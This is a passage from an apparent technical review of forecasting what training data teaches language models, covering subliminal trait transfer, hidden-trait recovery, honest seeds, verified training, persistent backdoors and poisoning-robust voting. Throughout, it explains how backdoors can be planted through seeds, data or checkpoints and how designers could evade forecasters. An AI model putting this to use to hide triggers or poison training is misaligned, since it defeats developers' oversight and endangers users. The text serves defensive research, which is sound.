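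The training data for the main experiment favored pandas, Ronald Reagan, the United Kingdom or New York City, but people and language models had removed everything that seemed related to these subjects. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing related to them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each as its favorite.

| Favorite | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
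|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicts the direction of change correctly in three of four cases. Its predictions are close for pandas and the United Kingdom, but it greatly underestimates the change for Reagan and predicts a rise for New York City when the actual result was a collapse. These are the best results from a range of scaling factors, so they probably overstate the method's accuracy, because a forecaster can't pick the best factor before knowing the outcome.

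However, the method needs little compute. The panda prediction took about 450 seconds on one GPU, compared with about 2,500 for the fine-tuning. Four examples were enough to predict that the preference for Reagan would rise, but every example in that data set carried the bias. *From Data to Behavior* leaves mixtures of biased and ordinary data to future work. A backdoor would probably be even harder to predict, because the method adds the same vector to every question, while a backdoor changes behavior only when the trigger is present.

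The AI company Goodfire reports a higher score with a related technique, which it is building into a commercial product. Its own account, *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026), deals with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Goodfire runs the pairs through a model whose internal concepts it has already identified, and checks which concepts distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. It reports that the resulting predictions match what the model learns with an R² of 0.9, meaning they account for 90% of the variation. This score isn't comparable to an AUROC of 0.801, which measures yes-or-no predictions of specific failures across many data sets.

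In Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs, Goodfire found a group of pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request because it was framed as fiction. Training on Dolci did make models more likely to answer harmful requests, and Goodfire says that correcting the data prevented this and kept the performance gains. In other cases, Goodfire could predict a problem but only partly fix it. Models still invented web links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, and still flattered users who sent them nonsense about physics.

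As a check, Goodfire added goblins to some of the answers in the training data, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including in unrelated contexts. The method found the cause and removed the effect. But anyone reading the altered answers could see the goblins, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method would work against a designer who hides what a model will learn from the data.

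### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data, which they called *subliminal learning*. In the standard experiment, a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers keep only the answers made up entirely of numbers. They then train a "student" on those answers. The student starts as a copy of the same original model and never sees the instruction. After training, it says "owl" much more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

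Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the work, states in a summary that the effect can also pass on misalignment and occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same base model towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The inputs needn't mention owls because the student learns to imitate a model that differs from it only in its preference for owls.

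The signal may be simple. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces it to a single direction in the teacher's activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers almost eliminated the effect, and adding it to a model without the instruction was enough to produce the effect. This may help explain why averaging activations, as *From Data to Behavior* does, sometimes reveals the trait.

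A forecaster would also need to know which trait will appear, and the teacher's instruction doesn't fully determine that. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much more likely students became to name each of 30 colors, cities or animals. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher instructed to love emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

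The student also does not reliably learn whether the teacher liked the thing in question. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026), the original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of its answers. Students of cat-loving teachers did so in 42%, and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%. The teacher's attitude mattered much more for other traits, such as the color crimson.

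### Whether low-rank fine-tuning causes the effect

Most of these experiments use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains a small addition,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where A and B are thin matrices, α is a fixed scale, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the addition can have. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight.

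In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues reported that subliminal learning was weak at very low LoRA ranks, strongest at intermediate ranks and weak again at high ranks, and that it disappeared under full fine-tuning. They concluded that it was a fragile side effect of LoRA. If they were right, a developer could avoid it by training all the weights.

Feng, Springer and colleagues replied in November, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), that the pattern came from using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank. Low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named cats as its favorite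 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small data set many times didn't have the same effect.

This refutes the claim that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Feng and colleagues propose that anything that favors simple solutions, such as a low rank, a penalty on large changes or more varied data, strengthens the effect. But they chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so a developer who tunes it for another purpose may see a weaker effect.

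The gap between 87% and 3% matters more for forecasting than the dispute about its cause. Both students trained on the same data, so a forecaster that uses only the data must make the same prediction for both and will be badly wrong about one of them. It also needs information about the training algorithm. A general estimate of how hazardous a data set is, which is mostly what Chen and colleagues' forecaster provides, can't capture this difference.

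Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, and this finding still stands. They trained students on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. One student named wolves in 98% of its answers under the same prompt, 13% with no system prompt, and 1% with a prompt that identified the model as Qwen. The prompt worked much like a trigger, though nobody had designed it as one, and a tester who used the wrong prompt would have missed the preference. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the same default prompt they had used in training, so their results don't contradict this finding.

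### Recovering a hidden trait

Data that look meaningless to a reader can still contain enough information to identify the teacher's instruction. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show why. Suppose the teacher answers each query x under a secret system prompt s*. A forecaster with a copy of the original model can try any other prompt s and measure how poorly the model then predicts the teacher's answers. On average, this loss is

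L(s) = H + E[ KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) ) ],

where p is the model's distribution over answers, E averages over queries, and H doesn't depend on s. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only if they are identical. The true prompt therefore gives the lowest possible loss, and under mild conditions no other prompt does as well.

Trying every prompt is impossible, so Hu and colleagues search in two stages. They first replace the system prompt with a list of adjustable vectors and tune these to fit the data. Then they ask the model to repeat its "system prompt" in words, and build the answer one sentence at a time, keeping those that best predict the data. On data sets of 10,000 number sequences, this method identified the teacher's favorite animal in 18 of 20 runs. A typical result described an assistant "with a profound love for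 cats". The best existing method they tried succeeded in 7 of 20 runs, and most never succeeded.

Their method, SALVE, does not require training a student, so a forecaster can use it before the training run. It sometimes found the trait even in data that had no effect on the student, which makes it better at detecting hidden signals than at predicting harm. When they mixed the sequences with unrelated data, SALVE found the trait in every mixture that still changed the student's behavior. It was less reliable when they gave the teacher its trait by altering its activations instead of prompting it.

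Other methods look for the trait after training. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes in a student's weights into words and could name nearly every student's trait from a single trained model.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) described a method called STIFLE that compares several models. One teacher model generates data sets for different tasks, and the developer trains a separate copy of the base model on each. A hidden trait should change all the copies in much the same way, whereas the skills they learn should differ.

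For any direction v in the space of weights, let c be how far a training run moves the model along v. Egan and colleagues define the direction's inconsistency as

ρ(v) = Var(c) / mean(c)²,

computed across the runs. If three runs move the model 9, 10 and 11 units along a direction, ρ is about 0.007. If they move it 2, 10 and 18 units, ρ is about 0.43. STIFLE takes the average change in the weights and scales down the parts that vary most between runs. If the trait's inconsistency is at most a tenth of any skill's, and the other assumptions hold, at most about 1% of the estimate (by squared length) points away from the trait.

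The developer can then exaggerate the direction STIFLE returns and see what changes. In tests with animal preferences on seven new tasks, models with the direction exaggerated began to mention the animal in unrelated answers, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance. Nobody had to know in advance which trait to look for. But STIFLE needs several training runs and always returns a direction, even when no trait exists.

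Its main assumption is that the trait affects every data set about equally. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that affects them unevenly is not much of a threat, because the student won't show it reliably. That is reasonable for a trait that a teacher passes on by accident. But a data designer who wants a backdoor needs the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present, and could put the relevant examples in just one of the data sets.

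### Innocent-looking and indistinguishable data

In subliminal learning, training on number sequences changes a model even though readers find nothing wrong with the data. This is not a practical version of an undetectable backdoor, because the sequences are computationally distinguishable from clean ones. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the average loss was 0.410 with the teacher's prompt and 0.523 with no prompt. Anyone who knows or guesses the prompt can efficiently compute both losses to check whether the data is more likely with the prompt, and the evidence grows with every example.

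Data can determine a secret that no known efficient method can find, as Gaussian pancakes do with their secret direction. The data also determine the prompt, but a search for it succeeds in practice. None of the work on subliminal learning contains a proof that some other secret would defeat every efficient search.

Poisoned data can survive a list of defenses and still be distinguishable from clean data, since the defenses may be too weak to detect the difference. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data survived eleven data-level defenses. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that these data do contain subtle traces of the hidden preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading the data.

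The same caution applies to defenses that succeed, because none of the experiments described here includes a designer who optimizes against the forecaster. Chen and colleagues leave deliberately obfuscated data to future work. The biased data in *From Data to Behavior* had been through keyword filters and human review, but nobody had adjusted it to make the paper's predictions wrong.

An AUROC of 0.801 is an average over data sets that somebody happened to build, so it can differ greatly from the soundness error, which is the success rate of the best designer. Suppose a forecaster wrongly passes 30% of harmful data sets, which is roughly what an accuracy of 69.7% implies if both error rates are equal. A designer with a private copy of the forecaster could write ten harmful data sets, test each one and submit one that passes. If the errors were independent, at least one of the ten would pass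 97% of the time.

A benchmark could estimate a forecaster's soundness error by giving a designer the forecaster's code and a computing budget, then reporting how often the designer's harmful data sets pass. The result would be only a lower bound, since a more capable designer might succeed more often.

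## Assumptions about the training process

Even a weak forecaster becomes safer to rely on if the developer takes choices away from the designer, and the random seed is the easiest choice to remove.

### What an honest seed prevents

Seed-based backdoors work because the attacker chooses the key and the random weights together. If someone else draws the weights, they are extremely unlikely to fit the attacker's key. Suppose an attacker fixes a key for the Fourier construction in advance, and the network has 1,000 hidden units. Each unit's inner product with the key has about a 2% chance of falling within 0.01 of a half-integer, so the probability that all 1,000 do is around 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹.

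This protection requires no detector, because if the data and the algorithm are the honest ones and the seed is random and independent of both, the model is a sample from honest training.

However, an honest seed does not make every architecture safe. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, an honestly drawn first layer still has colliding inputs. The honest seed ensures only that nobody knows them at the outset, so it protects the network only as long as they are hard to find. An honest seed also does not protect against backdoors planted through the data, since the argument that data could carry a backdoor into a network with a built-in interpreter already assumed an honest seed.

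### Three ways to get one

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways for a client to make sure that an outside trainer uses honest randomness.

The client can supply the randomness along with the data. A large model needs billions of random numbers, but a public pseudorandom generator can produce them from a short seed. The short seed also limits a dishonest client who wants to plant a backdoor before passing the model on to others. A client who sends the weights themselves can shape them to fit a key, but one who is allowed to send only a 256-bit seed has to try seeds one after another, provided the generator behaves like a random function.

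Alternatively, the trainer can prove that it sampled the randomness correctly. The proof has to show where the numbers came from, for example that a public generator produced them from a seed the trainer could not choose. Showing that the numbers look random is not enough, because samples from Gaussian pancakes also pass every efficient test.

The third option is a joint coin toss among several servers, using a protocol that Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. Each server picks a random string and publishes a *commitment* to it, a short fingerprint that hides the string but prevents the server from changing it later. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and add them bit by bit. The sum is uniformly random if at least one server is honest. Without the commitments, the last server to publish its string could choose it to produce any seed. Even with them, the last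 server to reveal its string can compute the result before the others and refuse to continue. If the others then start again, that server gets a second draw, so the protocol should penalize refusals.

### Commit, draw, train

An honest draw is not enough if the designer can still change the data afterwards. The steps have to come in this order:

1. The designer commits to the data set D, and the developer commits to the training algorithm T, including every setting and, if the run starts from an existing model, that model's weights.
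2. Several parties jointly draw the seed r.
3. The forecaster reads D, T and r, and passes or rejects the run.
4. If the run passes, a public generator expands r into any randomly drawn initial weights, the data order and every other random choice, and the developer trains the model.
5. An auditor checks that the finished model came from the committed D and T and the drawn r.

If the designer learns the seed before choosing the data, they can carry out the run in private and work out the weights before every step. They can then tailor each example to the weights it will meet. Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts y from x as wx and trains on squared error with a learning rate of 0.1. One example changes w to

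w + 0.2(y − wx)x.

A designer who knows that w is 0.3 and wants it to be 0.5 can submit x = 1 and y = 1.3. If w is actually −0.2, the same example moves it to 0.1. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe attackers who do this in real networks by building a batch of examples whose gradient points in a direction they choose. The three researchers know of no method for building examples that have the intended effect whatever the weights are.

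The order of the data must also come from the seed, because an attacker can steer training just by rearranging ordinary examples. A thousand examples have about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, so the choice of order can carry about 8,500 bits of information. A forecaster that treats the data as an unordered collection could not distinguish one order from another.

Choi and colleagues ensure that the data is fixed before the seed, without a second party. They compute the seed from a cryptographic hash of the whole data set, so changing one bit of one example produces unrelated initial weights and an unrelated order of training examples. They designed the method to stop a trainer from lying about which data produced a model, but it also stops a designer from tailoring examples to known initial weights.

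Deriving the seed from a hash of the data still allows *grinding*, which means trying many seeds and keeping a favorable one. The trainer may add a 32-bit number so that it can run several experiments, which allows about 4.3 billion seeds. A data designer could get more by changing a comma in the data and hashing it again. Billions of attempts are useless against odds of 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹, but they matter if honest training sometimes produces a harmful model by chance. If 1% of seeds turn a data set into a harmful model, a designer who can test 500 seeds will find a harmful one more than 99% of the time. If the seed is instead drawn jointly after the designer has committed to the data, the designer gets one attempt per submission.

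Choi and colleagues' protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at a task, because the training data do not exist before training starts. A developer could instead commit to the tasks and the scoring code and treat the model's attempts as part of the computation. The auditor would then have to check how the attempts were generated as well as how the model learned from them.

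### What a proof of training establishes

The last step of the protocol matters when someone other than the developer carries out the run, such as an outside company or an AI agent. *Verified training* gives the developer evidence that the agreed run took place. In the strongest version, the trainer produces a cryptographic proof that the committed model is T(D, r), where D and r are the data and seed in two other commitments. An honest trainer can always produce such a proof, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false claim. If the proof is also *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing else about the weights or the data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the algorithm stays public, because the verifier has to know what is being proved.

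Such proofs treat training as a huge system of equations. For example, every entry of a matrix product is a sum. A method called *sumcheck* lets the verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30. Each round uses a random challenge that a cheating trainer is very unlikely to pass. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

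A valid proof of training shows only that the model is T(D, r), the output of training algorithm T on data D with random seed r. If D is poisoned, the trainer can still truthfully prove that the model was trained on D as specified. If the trainer chose r, a valid proof does not rule out a backdoor planted through the seed.

The proof links the forecast to the delivered model. The forecaster judges T(D, r), so without the proof the trainer could swap the data afterward and make the forecast useless. If the forecaster has soundness error s and a false proof passes verification with probability at most δ, a harmful model is accepted with probability at most s + δ. Even when verified training makes δ tiny, the forecaster's error s is unchanged.

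Zero-knowledge proofs make forecasting difficult because they hide the training data that a forecaster has to read. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), suggests a way around this. The provider commits to the data and the weights, proves that the weights came from training on that data, and later evaluates functions that auditors choose. An auditor could in principle choose a forecaster as the function and learn only its output.

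### What verified training costs

A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first zero-knowledge system for fine-tuning large language models with LoRA. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, one GPU would need between 14 and 29 days to prove a run of 10,000 steps. Proving is slow partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. A single step of a 7-billion-parameter model involves about 2.9 terabytes of these values, which fit on a GPU only because the system handles one layer at a time.

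*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 16.8 seconds per step for LoRA of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. At those rates, 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four days. A laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. But Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model used, so it is hard to say how much of an improvement these proving times are.

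Proving the training of all the weights takes much more computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical at the scale of language models with current techniques, so in *zkLLMPoT* they prove a test result instead. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks test inputs, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations for a 13-billion-parameter model takes 131 seconds, however long the training took. The trainer cannot tune the model to the test, because the weights are fixed before the auditor picks the inputs. Like any other test, though, this one is weak against backdoors, because an auditor without the key will practically never pick a trigger.

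Spot checks add far less overhead but give a weaker guarantee. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer keeps a signed log with a fingerprint of the data and the weights at every step, and the system replays a random 1% of the steps. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. The fast version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot tamper with it.

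In their experiments, the system caught nearly all data tampering on the scale that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. But they spread the tampering evenly over the training run. If a trainer uses undeclared data in k steps, checking a random 1% of steps will miss all k with probability 0.99ᵏ. That probability is 0.7% for 500 steps and 99% for a single step. Choi and colleagues' tests need less computation, adding about 1.3% to the total, but they also miss a modest amount of extra data in a few parts of the run. Choi and colleagues say they cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

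Replay is also inexact, because two runs with the same data and seed rarely end in exactly the same weights. Hardware varies slightly in how it rounds and adds numbers, and without correction these differences are in effect an extra part of the seed, omitted from M = T(D, r), that nobody draws or checks. An auditor who allows for them has to tolerate small discrepancies, and Choi and colleagues warn that a trainer could use small changes to the weights to insert a backdoor. Some newer systems remove the differences by making the hardware's arithmetic reproducible.

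### Starting from an existing checkpoint

Everything so far works best for a model trained from scratch. But the reviewer in the opening example has to approve a fine-tuning run, which starts from the weights of an existing model (a *checkpoint*). Those weights are neither random nor neutral, and replacing them with weights generated from an honest seed would discard what the model has learned.

Proofs of fine-tuning take the starting checkpoint as given. Liao and colleagues prove the updates to the small LoRA addition, while the base model stays fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* ties its proof to a digest of the initial weights, which identifies them but does not show whether they contain a backdoor. Liu and Sharma's verifier needs a trusted copy of the complete initial state. Choi and colleagues describe an extreme case without a trusted initial state, in which a trainer declares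 that the run started from the finished model and provides a correct record of a training run with no steps.

To rule out tampered weights, a developer would have to verify every training run in the model's history, back to an honestly generated random initialization. If every run is verified, the weights can be influenced only through the data and algorithms of each run, all of which a forecaster could in principle examine. But Liu and Sharma demonstrated this kind of verification only up to 2 billion parameters, and the strongest models are far larger.

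Starting from a checkpoint also weakens the commit-then-draw protocol, because the designer may know the starting weights before writing any data, particularly if the designer is a copy of the same model. The seed then hides only the data order and any newly added weights. This could matter because, in subliminal learning, a teacher passes on its traits mainly to students that share its base model. A developer with several suitable checkpoints could pick one at random after the designer commits to the data. The designer could try to write data that work on all of them, but that is presumably harder.

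The greater risk is that an earlier system both shaped the checkpoint and writes the new data. The main objection to the interpreter argument was that no developer would build an interpreter for hidden programs into the starting network. An earlier system might build one, and the later data would then need to supply only the program. No experiment described so far shows a model doing this, but a developer who doesn't know where the checkpoint came from cannot rely on the objection.

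### When the designer chooses the algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues say that verified training covers only clients who buy computing power. They call the case where the client also buys machine-learning expertise "considerably harder to handle" and leave it to future work.

Undetectability is relative to an honest training algorithm, and if the designer also writes the algorithm, there is no agreed honest version to compare it with. The designer could propose an architecture with a frozen random first layer, or one that ends in an obfuscated circuit, and give plausible reasons for either.

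An honestly drawn seed helps only if every random-looking number in the run comes from it. A designer who isn't allowed to choose the seed could instead write the same tampered numbers into the code as a "fixed random matrix", which would make the seed-based backdoor part of T. The developer should therefore reject any long table of unexplained constants, or regenerate it from the drawn seed. Such tables include frozen random layers in old checkpoints.

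A stricter rule would let the designer choose only from a list of standard algorithms and settings. Choosing among 1,000 configurations gives the designer about ten bits of influence, whereas the influence they have by writing their own program is limited by its length. But under this rule the designer could no longer contribute new training methods, which may be the reason for hiring them. In RSI Arena, for example, the AI agents wrote their own training procedures, and a fixed list would have ruled out much of that work.

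### Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

A developer who cannot verify where a model came from may train it further on trusted data to remove any backdoor. This training can damage a backdoor only as a side effect. Trusted data contain no triggers, so the training never penalizes the model's response to one.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every neural network N, there is a network N′ that computes the same function, is only a constant factor larger and one layer deeper, and does not change under gradient descent, whatever the loss function. They call this property *persistence*.

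The proof puts three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Suppose all three copies output 1. Changing any single weight in one copy can at most turn its vote into 0, and the majority is still 1. The final unit checks whether the sum of the votes reaches 1.5. When the copies agree, the sum is 0 or 3, so a small change to the threshold or to the weight of a vote makes no difference. Since a small change in any single weight doesn't affect the output, every entry of the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

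The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, for three reasons. First, a developer who fine-tuned the network would notice that it learned nothing, because fine-tuning would not change it. Second, the proof covers only losses that depend on the weights solely through the network's outputs. It does not cover *weight decay*, which many developers add to shrink all the weights slightly at every step regardless of the output. Third, the vote does not protect against random noise in all the weights at once, which could alter all three copies.

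The signature backdoor is a more realistic threat because it can persist while the rest of the model learns normally. On an input without a valid signature, the checking component outputs a negative number, which a final ReLU turns into zero. Small changes to the component's weights leave the output at zero, so the gradient for those weights is also zero. Only someone with the signing key can produce an input that changes this. Weight decay would still shrink the component, and a developer who reads the weights might recognize it.

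Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors can be made persistent. A rough calculation suggests that the Fourier backdoor is fragile if further training changes the hidden layer. In the earlier example, where the key has length 20, an unrelated random change of about 0.01 to each hidden weight typically moves the inner products with the key by about 0.2. The backdoor needs these products to stay close to half-integers, and an error of 0.25 is enough to stop a cosine from reliably changing sign.

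The 2026 backdoor survives any training of the later layers that keeps them within the required bounds, because the collision happens in the first layer, before they have any effect. But the theorem requires the first layer to stay frozen. With 1,000 inputs and 50 first-layer outputs, the planted vector works to a precision of around one part in a million. Unrelated changes of 0.001 to each first-layer weight would make the key holder's collisions about a thousand times worse and remove most of an advantage that the theorem puts in the thousands. A developer who suspects such a backdoor could therefore weaken it without finding the key, by training the first layer or adding a little noise to it.

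## Assumptions about the data designer

An honest seed and a verified run still leave the designer free to choose the data. In the forecasting game, the designer may submit anything that an efficient procedure can produce, but real designers may be more limited. ARC lists four limits on an attacker that researchers could study in place of the one in its own formal game, where chance picks the trigger:

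- The original model comes from a data set, and the attacker may alter only a certain fraction of it.
- The attacker may choose the trigger, but it has to satisfy a formal condition that is expensive to check.
- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
- The defender can see a record of the attacker's computation.

ARC had in mind attackers who modify a model, but most of these limits also make sense for a designer who writes data.

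### A small share of the data

A small share of poisoned data is not reassuring by itself. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

A developer who expects a limited number of bad examples can limit the influence of each one. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the data into disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. Each example reaches only one model, so it can change at most one vote.

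Suppose 100 models vote 65 to 35 for an answer, and each altered training example can change at most one vote. Each changed vote moves from the leading answer to its rival, so 14 changes leave the result at 51 to 49, and 15 produce a tie. Altering any 14 examples therefore can't change the answer, whatever the examples contain, however much computing power the designer has, and even if nobody detects them.

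This count comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) and assumes that an altered example stays in the same part. Levine and Feizi instead use a hash of each example's content to assign it to a part, so adding or deleting one example never moves the others. But an altered example may move to another part, which can change two votes. Under their rule, the 65–35 vote survives 14 insertions or deletions but only seven alterations.

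The guarantee is only that the bad examples did not change the answer, which can still be wrong. A model that always gives the same answer, for example, is perfectly stable. The guarantee also covers one input at a time, so a developer can check the vote on an input once it arrives but cannot list in advance all the inputs on which the vote would be close.

Splitting the training data among many models lowers accuracy because each model learns from so little data. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 models on about 50 images each. The individual models were right 77% of the time, and their vote was right 96% of the time. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and provably could not be changed by inserting or deleting up to 448 training images. CIFAR-10 is harder. With 50 models, the vote was right for 70% of the test images, and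 for half of the test images it was safe from up to nine insertions or deletions. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the vote was safe from only five insertions or deletions, because weaker models agree less often.

If the designer can change only labels, the defense loses much less accuracy. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models together reached 89% accuracy, and for half of the test images, 392 wrong labels could not change the prediction. This guarantee does not cover a designer who writes whole examples, because that designer also controls the inputs.

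### The best possible guarantee

Hanneke and colleagues worked out how well any learner can do against such a designer. The designer may replace a fraction η of the training examples and knows which input the developer will test, while the learner doesn't. If some rule in the class that the learner considers labels every input correctly, the lowest error rate that the learner can guarantee is

Θ(dη).

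Θ means that the formula is right up to a constant factor, and the lower bound applies only up to an error of 1%. Here d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. They can split three points in all eight ways if the points don't lie on one line, but they can't split any set of four points in all sixteen ways.

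The learner that achieves this bound also splits its n examples into about 7ηn parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote. With a million examples and η = 0.1%, the designer can replace 1,000 examples and the learner makes 7,000 parts, so the designer can affect at most a seventh of the models. But each model has only about 143 examples to learn from, which is too few for a class with a large VC dimension. Using fewer parts would give each model more data, but the same 1,000 bad examples could then affect a larger share of the votes.

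ARC notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless the bad share is far below one in a billion. Networks usually learn from much less data than this theory suggests, so splitting and voting may work better in practice. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this method is within a constant factor of the best possible defense if the conjecture in its title is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible.

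The guarantee gets weaker when no rule fits the data perfectly. Suppose a learner sees a record of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next toss will match the majority. The designer knows how the next toss will land and may change 1% of the record. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so by changing 100 tosses the designer can make the learner's prediction wrong about 98% of the time. With an unaltered record, the learner would be wrong only half the time.

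A learner can limit this damage by randomizing, so that a small change in the record changes its prediction only slightly. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the best possible learner of this kind has an additional error of about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For the coin, that is on the order of 10 percentage points instead of 48. With a suitable learner, this guarantee holds even if the designer sees the learner's random choices before changing the data.

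### Voting on language

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and changing one token can alter everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes two guarantees. *Stability* means that bad training examples can't change the text at all, and *validity* means that they can't turn it into a particular harmful text.

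Validity, meaning that the chosen word is harmless, is often easier to guarantee than the choice of a particular word. Suppose 100 models split 65 to 35 between two harmless words. Changing 15 votes is enough to tie them. A harmful word that starts with no votes needs at least 34 changed votes to beat both, which would leave the harmless words with 33 each.

Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that an AI agent's calls to outside tools would be valid when the designer alters up to 0.5% of the data. Splitting and voting reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. But every model has to run for every token, and Ghitu and Wicker say the resulting delay remains an unsolved problem.

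### When one system writes everything

These guarantees no longer hold if a single AI system writes all the data. That system then controls every part, and all 100 models may learn the same backdoor and vote for the harmful answer. This case is realistic, since Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, study AI researchers that propose both the training methods and the data.

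A developer who buys data from several suppliers can make an assumption about how many suppliers are bad, instead of how many examples are. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a bad supplier may corrupt everything it delivers. The developer trains one "teacher" model on each supplier's data, has the teachers jointly write new answers to all the prompts, and trains a fresh model on those answers. In the simplest version, each token's score is the lowest probability any teacher gives it, and the scores are then rescaled to add up to one. If one teacher gives a token 60% and another gives it 1%, its score before rescaling is 1%.

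In one experiment, both suppliers' data taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but one supplier's data also taught it to begin them with "Eagle:" and the other's with "Topaz:". The method suppressed the prefixes and kept the jokes. It also worked when the unwanted behavior was a preference for pandas or eagles that the teachers had picked up from number sequences.

The method requires that the developer knows which supplier each example came from, and that more suppliers teach the useful behavior than teach any single unwanted one. The second condition can fail even if the suppliers don't collude. If five suppliers all generate their data with the same AI model, they are effectively one designer, and an unwanted behavior from that model could appear in all five datasets.

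### A designer with less computing power

Hiding a trigger can take much less computation than finding it. A forecaster with far more computing power than the designer can replay the training run many times and search the resulting model for triggers, but may still not find one. Each bit that a designer adds to a secret key takes almost no extra computation and doubles the number of keys a forecaster would have to try. A laptop can generate a 128-bit key in a fraction of a second, but a forecaster that tried 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

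Computational indistinguishability already allows the forecaster far more computation than the designer. The designer might take n² steps and the forecaster n¹⁰, and the backdoor would still be undetectable. To find it by brute force, the forecaster needs an exponential advantage, which it has only if the designer can barely compute. For instance, the same forecaster would find a 40-bit key in about a microsecond.

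*Time-lock puzzles*, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996, let their maker choose how long the solution will take. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, which is the product of two large primes. This computes

r^(2^t) mod n.

Nobody knows how to skip steps or divide them among several computers without the primes. The maker knows the primes and can use them to replace the exponent 2^t with one smaller than n. If n has 2,048 bits and t is a trillion, the solver needs a trillion squarings, while the maker needs a few thousand multiplications.

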